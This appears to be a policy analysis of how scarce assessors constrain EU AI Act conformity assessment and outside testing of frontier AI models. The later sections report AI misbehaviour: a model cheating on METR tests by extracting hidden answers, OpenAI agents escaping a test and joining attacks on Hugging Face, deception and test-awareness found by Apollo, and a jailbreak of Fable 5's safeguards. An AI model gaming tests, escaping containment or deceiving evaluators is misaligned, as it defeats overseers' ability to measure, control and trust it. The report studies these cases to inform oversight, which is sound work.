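Lawmakers said they postponed the rules mainly because the standards, the national authorities and the frameworks for conformity assessment were late. They concluded that keeping the original dates risked significantly increasing companies' costs. The EU's medical device rules were also postponed partly because the people who were supposed to check compliance weren't ready.

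The regulation also narrows the definition of high-risk AI. A component that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone. Machinery now follows its own law, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that law by August 2028. Small and medium-sized companies may submit simplified technical documentation on an official form, which notified bodies must accept.

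The Commission has until August 2027 to publish guidelines on combining the AI Act with product laws, and to specify where a product law already gives equal protection, so that an AI requirement can be relaxed. This could leave makers of regulated products only a year before the rules apply. A company that prepares its file before then may have to redo parts of it, so companies have good reason to wait, which will likely cause another rush.

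### How many bodies can assess AI?

Probably very few third-party bodies could assess high-risk AI systems under the Act by late 2026, though the number is uncertain. DEKRA's *Standards for Trustworthy and Compliant AI* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the testing company announced it was the first certification body accredited for biometric AI under the Act. Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* describes the company as "officially authorized" to do these assessments, but accreditation shows only that a body is technically competent. Under the process described in *Notification*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, a body may assess systems under the Act only after the authorities have verified and designated it and informed the Commission and the other member states. DEKRA's announcement doesn't establish that these steps were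 complete.

Many member states were slow to appoint the authorities that run this process. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported that some were behind. The most specific count comes from the *EU AI Act Member State Transposition Status Tracker 2026*, published on an anonymous website, agentliability-eu.pages.dev. By April 2026, it listed six states that had completed or nearly completed their appointments: Cyprus, Finland, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania and Malta. Three more were close, and the other 18 included France, Germany and the Netherlands.

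This count is weak evidence. The site doesn't say who runs it, and it covers the Act's authorities in general, so a state on the list may still be unable to designate a notified body. The situation may also have improved since April. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, still described its own overview of the national authorities as a work in progress in June.

In October 2025, Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, warned the Commission that a shortage of assessors could "massively hinder" the Act and delay new products, Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup*. It also expected unclear rules to lead to incomplete applications, and very detailed requirements for staff qualifications to force notified bodies to employ many specialists. The association asked the authorities to build on existing device designations, since its members already certify AI products under official supervision.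 It also asked them to consider compensating notified bodies for their extra costs.

In May 2026, Team-NB warned that the bodies that assess medical devices might need an entirely new designation under the AI Act. It expected the designation procedures to start in early 2027 at the earliest, because the EU and the member states first had to adopt the rules for them. That would leave about a year and a half to designate the bodies and then assess the products. Team-NB predicted bottlenecks towards the end of the transition period and a "failed implementation" for medical AI if policy didn't change.

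Team-NB's doubts about the schedule are reasonable, although it has an interest in easier designation and in compensation for its members. Even the newest bodies under the device regulations took about two years to be designated. At that pace, a body that applies in early 2027 would be designated under the AI Act in early 2029, several months after the rules start to apply.

### The second approval for medical AI

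The July regulation deals with part of this problem. A notified body for devices may assess AI without a separate AI designation if the authorities have already checked, among other things, its independence and its staff's knowledge of AI. The original Act also allowed this, but bodies that use this option must now apply for the AI designation by 28 January 2028.

It isn't entirely clear what happens after that date. According to the preamble, bodies should have this power for 18 months from 27 July 2026, which suggests that it ends in January 2028, but the article only requires them to apply by then. If the power does end, it ends six months before the AI requirements become mandatory for medical devices, and a body that applied on the last day would need its designation within those six months to avoid an interruption. If a pending application is enough to keep the power, existing bodies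 can continue and the problem is much smaller. The Commission could prevent a lot of trouble by settling this early.

Lawmakers also made the new designation easier to obtain. A body that works under several product laws has to apply for its AI designation only once and can reuse documents from its earlier designations. It can also go through a single procedure for the AI Act and a product law if that product law provides for one. The benefit for bodies that assess medical devices therefore depends partly on whether the MDR and IVDR do so.

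Each AI designation will consist of codes, as device designations do. Some codes correspond to product laws, some to types of biometric system, and others to the underlying technology. This should keep assessors from evaluating systems they don't understand, but it may also further reduce the number of bodies each company can use. If half of the 19 IVDR bodies obtain the code for AI in diagnostics, and half of those cover the technology in the tissue program, the company would have about five to choose from, or perhaps fewer if some don't accept its kind of diagnostic.

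### Will medical AI stay under the Act?

The Commission's December 2025 proposal to reform the device rules could make much of this preparation unnecessary. It would move the MDR and IVDR from Section A of the Act's list of product laws to Section B. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products covered by Section A laws, but under Section B they would apply to devices only once the EU wrote them into the device rules.

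After such a move, notified bodies wouldn't need a separate AI designation to assess medical devices, and the twelve-person company would follow only one set of rules. Patients would depend on the Commission to write equivalent AI requirements into the device rules. They might lose little protection if it did so quickly, but if it took years, assessors would have to judge medical AI under the general device requirements, which already cover safety and performance but cover AI-specific risks, such as biased training data, in less detail.

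Lawmakers considered removing medical products from the Act during the negotiations on the July regulation, but decided against it. TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warned in September that the device reform could still remove them. When the Council adopted its position in December, the TÜV-Verband still objected to weaker safety requirements for AI, so the issue seems unresolved.

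Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that Parliament would vote on the reform in December. Until Parliament and the Council agree on a text, notified bodies risk paying for an AI designation they won't need. Bodies that were laying off staff in 2025 are especially likely to wait. If the reform then fails or keeps medical AI under the Act, those that waited will have lost much of the preparation time.

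### What existing systems may do meanwhile

AI systems that are already on sale get more generous treatment than legacy medical devices. If a provider lawfully sells at least one unit before the rules for that kind of system apply, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements. It doesn't have to apply to a notified body by a certain date. The exemption ends if the provider significantly changes the design, but in most cases it has no end date. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

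This exemption benefits biometric companies most. If the stadium program goes on sale in November 2027, its maker can sell it for years without a notified body assessing it. A rival that launches in January 2028 may have to wait a year for its certificate, even if its program makes fewer mistakes. The exemption keeps existing products out of the queue, so the AI Act shouldn't cause the kind of mass recertification that overwhelmed the device bodies, but it leaves the oldest systems unchecked for longest.

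If the company gets the tissue program on the market before 2 August 2028, the AI requirements won't apply until it makes a significant change. It still needs an IVDR certificate first, and new certificates mostly take 13 to 24 months. The company has until about July 2027 to sign its assessment contract if the assessment takes 13 months, but it is already too late if the assessment takes 24.

Many companies will probably make the same calculation, and their files would reach notified bodies in the same year as the last files for legacy devices. Some providers may also avoid improving their software, or describe large changes as small ones, to keep the exemption. How often this happens will depend on what the authorities count as a significant change, especially whether they include retraining the same program on new data.

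### Who would be served first?

The evidence from medical devices suggests that notified bodies' existing clients will have an advantage in medical AI. The Act lets them add the AI procedures to the quality management system their notified body already knows. The body then only has to examine what is new, whereas it has to review everything for a first-time applicant.

Biometric companies are new to notified bodies, as most diagnostics makers were in 2022. Large companies got a disproportionate share of the few assessment places then, and they probably will again if the standards are late. A company that already uses a large testing firm for other products may also find it easier to get an appointment. These predictions could be wrong if many bodies enter the market or few new biometric systems need assessment.

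Makers will also have reason to describe their systems differently, most of all where doing so avoids a notified body:

- *Biometrics.* The list of high-risk uses leaves out systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be. The stadium company could have fans register a photograph with their ticket and check only that the two faces match. This is a real change to the product, and it may even be better for privacy, but it no longer finds a banned fan who uses someone else's name.
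- *Medical software.* A program that stays in the MDR's lowest class avoids the notified body and the high-risk AI rules together. The Act therefore increases the reward for modest claims like those of the AI scribes. If the device reform moves more software into that class, those programs will escape both as well.
- *Other products.* Whether a component has a safety function depends on the purpose its provider states. A provider could present a feature as a convenience, although this fails if a malfunction would endanger people.

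Makers of hiring software have less to gain from avoiding the high-risk classification, because they don't need a notified body anyway. The Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task. But the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, such as one that ranks applicants. By wrongly claiming the exemption, a provider would save some paperwork but risk a fine.

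### Could the delay let capacity catch up?

There is a good case that medical device bodies could handle the additional work the AI Act creates. Many had more assessors than work in 2025, and medical AI is still a small part of what they do. The bodies in Team-NB's survey received 105 applications for AI products that year under the two device regulations. If the AI Act added 20 working days to each, the total would be 2,100 days, or about ten people's work for a year. Almost 4,900 people do assessments across all notified bodies. Even if applications increased fivefold, fifty trained specialists could do the additional work.

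This calculation leaves out training and assumes that specialists work where the applications arrive. The first assessments will also be slow because nobody has done them before. Still, the calculation suggests that the main obstacle for medical AI is obtaining permission to assess it, more than the total number of assessors. The delay therefore helps only if member states use it to designate notified bodies. According to Team-NB, almost two years of the original transition had already passed largely unused. Uncertainty about the device reform gives everyone another reason to wait.

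For biometric systems, finishing the standards would probably shorten the queue more than training assessors would, because providers that fully apply the standards can check their own systems instead of using a notified body. But this wouldn't show whether the systems work as well as their providers claim. If the standards are vague or easy to satisfy, some systems that an outside assessor would have rejected will go on sale.

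## How testing time for frontier models is rationed

Developers of frontier models usually choose the release date themselves and rarely wait for outside evaluators. So when evaluators are scarce, they mostly ration their time by testing fewer things, testing less thoroughly or skipping a model altogether. One exception was GPT-5.6, which OpenAI first released to a small group of partners at the US government's request while testing continued.

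Testing schedules can be tight, as they were for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity group got access on 26 October 2026, delivered preliminary findings four days later and received updated versions on 6 November. It delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. SecureBio had 18 days to test the model, but only a week with the versions closest to launch.

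Even this short test led OpenAI to change the model. SecureBio tested a version without the separate filters that normally catch dangerous biological requests, to see how the model behaved on its own. This version rarely refused requests to help evade biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the update restored the model's own refusals as a second layer of protection.

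### Who does the testing

A handful of organisations do much of this work:

- *METR*, an American non-profit, measures how long a software task a model can finish by itself. It also reviews developers' own assessments of risk.
- *Apollo Research* tests for scheming, which means that a model covertly pursues goals its developers don't want.
- *SecureBio* tests whether a model could help someone misuse biology.
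- *Irregular*, formerly called Pattern Labs, tests hacking ability.
- *The UK AI Security Institute* (AISI), a government body, tests for hacking, chemical and biological misuse and loss of human control.
- *The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (CAISI) is its American counterpart and also tests models before release.

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had worked with all of these six except SecureBio on tests of models such as o3. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, acknowledges that few outside organisations can do such work rigorously and securely.

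There seems to be no count of evaluators' staff comparable to the surveys of notified bodies, but individual projects indicate the scale. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

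### What runs short

Testing is limited partly by a shortage of skilled people. In mid-2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test onto the internet, and about 700 of them took part in attacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Semafor reports that three outside investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and found about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents had done, along with more than 70,000 messages and files. That is about 72 transcripts per investigator per day. Many contained millions of tokens, or pieces of words, and one million tokens is more text than *War and Peace*, so the investigators can't have read most of the material themselves.

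Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need, among other things, expertise in frontier models and independence from the company they assess. Few people have both, since the obvious place to learn about frontier models is a company that builds them. Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) reported that an Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended, and that METR takes no money from frontier developers.

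Time before release is also getting shorter. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers got days instead of weeks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from 2024, shows what this rules out. The institute planned three tiers of testing:

| Tier | Method | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with quality checks and reporting |
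| Standard | Manual work and some attempts by experts to find dangerous behaviour | 1–2 weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert attacks, sometimes trials with human participants | Several weeks |

A worrying result in one tier of testing triggers the next tier. If a developer allows five days, the institute can run the automated tests but has no time left to investigate a worrying result. A short testing period therefore does the most harm for the models that most need further testing.

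Restricted access to a model limits how much testers can do in the time they have. Axios reported that testers often share one connection to the model, with a cap on its use. Suppose four testers share a connection that allows 600 test runs a day for five days. Each tester gets 750 runs, enough to try 250 dangerous tasks three times each. If the model succeeds at one of these tasks one time in twenty, three tries have a 14% chance of revealing it. Ten tries would have a 40% chance, and sixty about 95%. Short tests therefore tend to miss rare behaviors, which may still occur many times once millions of people use the model.

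Even with enough runs, a test may be too easy. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the institute built without planting any weaknesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in five hours. The institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer". Once a model passes the hardest test, evaluators can't tell how much more it can do.

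Harder tests cost more to build and run, and larger tests use more computing time. Chris Canal of the testing company EquiStamp told Axios that a developer had asked for a harder version of a hacking test, using serious unpublished software flaws. He would have to buy the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each on a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. Twenty of them would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran the test. By comparison, the funder Open Philanthropy expected its 2025 grants for research on capability testing to be between $200,000 and $5 million.

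Models can spoil a test by cheating. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The model often exploited faults in the test, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

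| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR considered none of these numbers robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on the long-term trend and other scores OpenAI had shared. An extra week with the model would not have fixed the test, though it might have given METR time to write new tasks.

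Security requirements also limit who can do the testing. Evaluators studying how a model might help someone make a weapon need details they must not leak. They may also need a version of the model without safeguards, which would be dangerous if stolen. Open Philanthropy warned that growing security requirements would make outside access harder. A university group without secure facilities may be unable to test the most dangerous abilities, even if it has the right experts.

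Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that the short windows, limited access and expensive tests all feel "downstream" of one problem, that companies give access voluntarily. If he is right, hiring more evaluators would help less than hiring more assessors does at a notified body, because ten more biologists can't lengthen a four-day window. Developers can lengthen it by giving access earlier, and they can also give each tester a separate connection.

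### What evaluators had for recent models

These are some of the published details for models from 2026:

| Model | Outside evaluators | Time | Access | Reported limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | SecureBio, AI Security Institute | SecureBio 18 days, AISI unknown | Versions with relevant safeguards disabled | AISI's results don't apply to the public version with safeguards |
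| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol (June–July) | METR, Apollo Research | Unknown | METR: final version, version without safeguards, full written reasoning | METR got no robust measurement |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Apollo Research, and METR for Anthropic's risk report | Unknown | Apollo: one saved version | Apollo declined to give a formal assessment |
| Google, internal models (early 2026) | METR | Unknown | Most capable models, full written reasoning, non-public information | Google approved which non-public information METR disclosed |
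| xAI, Grok models | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| DeepSeek, Chinese open-weight models | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The Apollo entries come from Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, and the Google entry comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. A model marked "Unknown" may still have been tested, because system cards, the documents developers publish about a model's abilities and safety tests, sometimes leave out the evaluators' names or methods. Even for GPT-6.2 Astra, the published dates cover only one evaluator.

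Differences in testing time and access make it hard to judge a claim that outsiders tested a model. Two developers can both truthfully make this claim even if one gave a team three weeks with a version without safeguards and the other gave it three days with the public version.

### Who gets tested and who doesn't

Risk affects the order in which frontier models are tested more than it affects the order at a notified body. The AI Security Institute wrote in 2024 that it concentrated on models likely to match or surpass the best existing ones, because it would learn most about the frontier from them. It sometimes identified these models by the amount of computing used to train them. The institute acknowledged that this could miss other risky systems.

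But evaluators can choose only among models whose developers give them access. Apollo's list of its work for system cards has 16 entries from August 2024 to July 2026, of which twelve concern OpenAI models, three Anthropic models and one a Meta model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds another Apollo assessment that September. METR's early-2026 project covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A smaller developer is likely to be a low priority for evaluators and may lack the staff to set up secure access for them.

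Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so outsiders can test it after release without permission or the limits of a shared connection. But the developer can't recall the copies if testers find something dangerous, so testing before release would be especially valuable. OpenAI has shown that some outside review is possible by having third parties examine its safety work for gpt-oss, an open-weight model.

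Small updates get less attention than launches. A company can give a model new tools or change its safeguards without renaming it, and evaluators may not get access again. The AI Security Institute suggested new tests after significant changes, such as connecting a model to web search. The medical device rules, by contrast, require the maker of a certified product to submit significant changes to its notified body.

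Models that a company uses only internally have no release date to prompt a test. They can still cause harm, as the Hugging Face attack showed. The attack happened during OpenAI's own testing, so an evaluation just before launch would have come too late to prevent it.

### Testing by permission

Manufacturers must use a notified body, though they can choose which one, while AI developers can usually decline outside assessment altogether. This affects what the public learns about different companies. Apollo reported in 2025 that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. In 2026 it found that Meta's Muse Spark was the model most aware of being tested. These findings don't show that Anthropic and Meta make the worst models, because a company that invited no outside assessors could have worse ones.

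An evaluator that depends on invitations also has reason to go easy on the developers that invite it. "You have to stay on their good side," Chan told Axios. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat its evaluation as robust formal oversight.

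There is little sign so far that evaluators lose access for criticizing developers. Apollo worked on two more Anthropic releases after its harsh finding about Opus 4, and OpenAI chose METR for further work after METR had reported GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and investigated the Hugging Face attack. But this is weak evidence, because outsiders would rarely find out if an evaluator softened a conclusion or a developer quietly stopped inviting one.

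The developer also helps decide what outsiders examine. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged tests of long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. The outside teams used their own methods, but they could not choose on their own to inspect the company's security or how its managers decided to release the model.

### How far this is from an audit

Brundage and his co-authors use a stricter standard. In their definition, an audit of a frontier developer verifies its safety and security claims and judges its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep access to non-public information. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found that no such audits existed at the end of 2025:

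| | Usual practice in 2025 | Full audit |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Sending requests to the model, often with no more access than customers have | Model internals, training, company records and staff interviews |
| Subject | Mostly the model | The whole company, including its security and internal use of AI |
| Timing | One-off tests | Regular reviews, extra ones after major changes, and automated monitoring |
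| Terms | Individual, confidential contracts | Standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for lenient auditors |
| Independence | Reliance on the company's goodwill and sometimes its money | Disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period before auditors and company staff switch sides |

One proposal for auditing frontier AI companies has four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the best of current practice and the recommended baseline for all frontier AI. METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk is among the first examples, according to the proposal. At level 2, the near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on what the company tells them. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet.

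The co-authors include employees of METR, Apollo and other evaluators, who would gain work if companies adopted the proposal. But their account of the gap fits what evaluators have published about individual tests, such as METR's warning about its agreement with OpenAI.

Full audits would also take far more of the evaluators' time. Apollo's project at OpenAI, which covers only scheming, takes 24 person-months. The same project at six developers would take 144 person-months, or twelve people for a year. Europe's notified bodies employ far more people than that, and the developers could easily afford it, but finding twelve suitable and independent people is harder. If nobody can find them, evaluators must choose between examining a few companies closely and many superficially.

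Brundage and colleagues want the number of auditors to grow quickly without a loss of quality. They suggest accrediting auditors and creating a separate body to supervise them. Governments would oversee the system but leave most audits to private organisations, because public agencies struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with the technology. Accreditation could itself become a bottleneck, as designation did for Europe's notified bodies. Letting experienced evaluators keep working while they apply could avoid part of this problem.

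### Other ways to use evaluators' time

Longer outside testing before release may not be the best use of scarce evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum argues that outside assessments complement a developer's internal testing but can't replace it. The company's staff know the model best and can run automated tests on it throughout training. On this view, it matters little if an outsider has only a week, as long as the company has tested for months. The weakness is that the people who judge the results work for a company that wants to launch. Outsiders can reduce this problem by repeating a sample of the company's tests or checking the reasoning behind them, which takes less time than repeating them all.

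Evaluators have come to doubt the usual practice of testing just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can cause harm inside the company long before launch. The danger also depends on how the company monitors and controls the model, which a test of the model alone can't show, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. METR adds that future models with fewer visible faults might have learned to hide them, and that testing just before release can't rule this out.

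Continuing reviews avoid the rush before a launch. METR designed its early-2026 project to assess each company at regular intervals, independently of product releases. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines an Anthropic risk report, METR had access to five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR published its review of the Opus 4.6 risk report five weeks after that model's release. A review published after release can't prevent a bad launch, but it can influence how the company uses the model and how it handles the next one.

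Some evaluators now work inside the companies. Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised similar access in September, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that November: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes plans for METR to examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors had missed.

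Developers also ration how deep these projects can go. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review some of OpenAI's alignment tests, for which Transluce says it does not have "employee-level" access. Transluce accepts no payment and controls its report, but OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and may ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will give its full findings to a committee of the OpenAI foundation's board.

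NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports a similar complaint from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. She said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there were no standards for such work yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

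By early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was publicly complaining that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale researchers warned the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Four months is plenty of time for a team of six by the standards of this field, but the team can't assess material it isn't allowed to see. Two months earlier, Apollo had warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such projects might achieve little without enough access and resources, or if developers ignored the findings.

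Some testing still has to happen just before release, because developers often don't finish the safeguards until then. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra's launch versions eleven days before the public did. An evaluator who had examined the model during training could have learned a lot about its knowledge of biology, but not whether the finished product would refuse to share it.

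## When testing becomes a condition of release

OpenAI voluntarily changed GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio's findings. In the summer of 2026, the US government showed that it could restrict or undo a release. If governments make testing a condition of release, a shortage of testers could delay frontier models much as a shortage of notified bodies delays medical devices. So far, political decisions seem to have caused more delay than the shortage of testers has.

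### The June order

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models. Under the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the process works like this:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) sets a classified threshold for hacking ability and decides which models reach it. These become "covered frontier models".
2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
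3. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access.

The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft in May allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. Participation is voluntary, and the order explicitly doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

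The government finalised the detailed framework in August but had not published it by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The non-profit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it. Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains the case. In November the administration declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) lists what outsiders therefore don't know, including which models the framework covers and whether developers may still share them with foreign governments.

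### Two models withdrawn and one held back

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department issued an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was for general use. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for selected organisations that defend computer systems. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

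| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The government imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models |
| 26 June | About 100 organisations regain Mythos 5, and OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 |
| 8 July | News reports say the government has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |

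The US government's directive to suspend access to Fable 5 followed a report in which Amazon researchers got around the model's safeguards and had it identify software flaws. Anthropic complained in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of its concern, and added in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models found the same flaws. It still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests.

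Quartz (2026) reports that two White House offices next asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 so that the government could test the model's security first, and that officials approved access customer by customer. OpenAI complied but said that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default.

Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, a think tank highly critical of the administration. He argues that OpenAI agreed to the request having just seen what happened to Anthropic, so its consent was voluntary in name only. This is plausible, and Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that the uncertainty shaped other companies' launches. But the system lacks much of what makes a licence useful to an applicant. A medical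 device company can read the legal requirements, and the regulator must eventually decide on its application. An AI developer doesn't know what threshold it has to meet, and can lose permission three days after launch even if it passed weeks of testing.

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a law sets out a transparent and fair process. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the American approach as volatile and argues that it undercuts global safety.

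### Were these models waiting for testers?

A shortage of testers would make models wait for testing to begin, and one company's launch would delay the next. Fable 5 did not face this delay at first. The US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had already spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. The US government withdrew the model because it disagreed with Anthropic about a later finding.

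Some of the following 18 days went into technical work. Anthropic had to build the filter, and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards. The number of days this took isn't public. The government also let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again before it let anyone use Fable 5, although Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so who the users were evidently mattered as well as the test results.

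The GPT-5.6 case is harder to judge. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI previewed the model with the government for a month before the limited launch, and describes an additional testing period afterward. CAISI was dealing with Anthropic's safeguards at about the same time, so it may have been short of staff for GPT-5.6, but no report of the launch mentions a shortage.

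Four dates for each model would largely settle such questions: when the government got access, when testing started, when the testers delivered their findings and when officials decided. The gaps between these dates would show how long the model waited for testing, how long the testing took and how long officials took to decide. Officials could publish the dates without revealing anything about the classified tests.

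American testing capacity seems thin. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), CAISI, whose new name includes "super intelligence", gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* notes that the order also spreads responsibility across the NSA and other security agencies instead of giving CAISI the central role. Those agencies may have many more testers, but they don't publish how many.

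There is also no public rule for the order of testing. Under the threshold, dangerous hacking ability partly determines which models the government examines, but if two covered models arrive in the same week, outsiders don't know which one it tests first.

Testers can also be available but have no model to test. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the British institute would not get the two companies' new models. By November, the institute was testing OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. More British testers would not have helped in September, because the institute lacked access to the models.

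### Europe's rule on outside evaluators

The EU has a written rule, though it is easier to satisfy than a certificate requirement. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, and developers can sign it to help show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Its safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test each model for every systemic risk (a risk of large-scale harm), in addition to testing it themselves.

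There are two exceptions. The first is for a model that is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process. The second is for a developer that searches early but finds no qualified evaluator. The code's example of a sufficient search is a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, but it may still release the model.

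Under the code, a shortage of evaluators therefore leaves a model without an outside test instead of delaying its release. No queue would form, so a regulator who looked for one would conclude that there were enough evaluators. The number of failed searches for an evaluator would be a better measure of the shortage.

The second exception is reasonable while there are so few evaluators, since otherwise a developer could lose months because evaluators can't hire enough staff. But the developer also judges who is qualified. Evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience testing models and good information security, and a developer could rule out nearly everyone by reading these criteria strictly. It could also offer terms that no good evaluator would accept. The AI Office could discourage both by asking for a list of the evaluators who responded and the reasons for rejecting each one.

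### Licensed private verifiers

Some American lawmakers would rather have governments license private verifiers than test AI systems themselves. California's Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm their systems caused. The bill did not pass that year.

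Such a scheme wouldn't make certification a condition of release, so a shortage of verifiers would mainly decide who got the legal protection. Large companies have the most to lose in court and would probably book first. The state would also have to approve the verifiers before they could start, a step that took about three years for Europe's notified bodies. And if developers chose and paid their verifiers, they could look for a lenient one, as the factories in Gujarat could.

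### Five teams and sixty releases

Suppose testing becomes a binding requirement when five qualified teams exist. A proper assessment takes one team six weeks, and each team spends 85% of its time on assessments. Together they have 5 × 52 × 0.85 = 221 team-weeks a year, enough for about 37 assessments. At an assumed $300,000 per tester, five teams of six people would cost $9 million, nearly CAISI's whole budget.

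If developers release 60 models and major updates a year, 23 go untested. Alternatively, the teams can test everything for about 3.7 weeks each.

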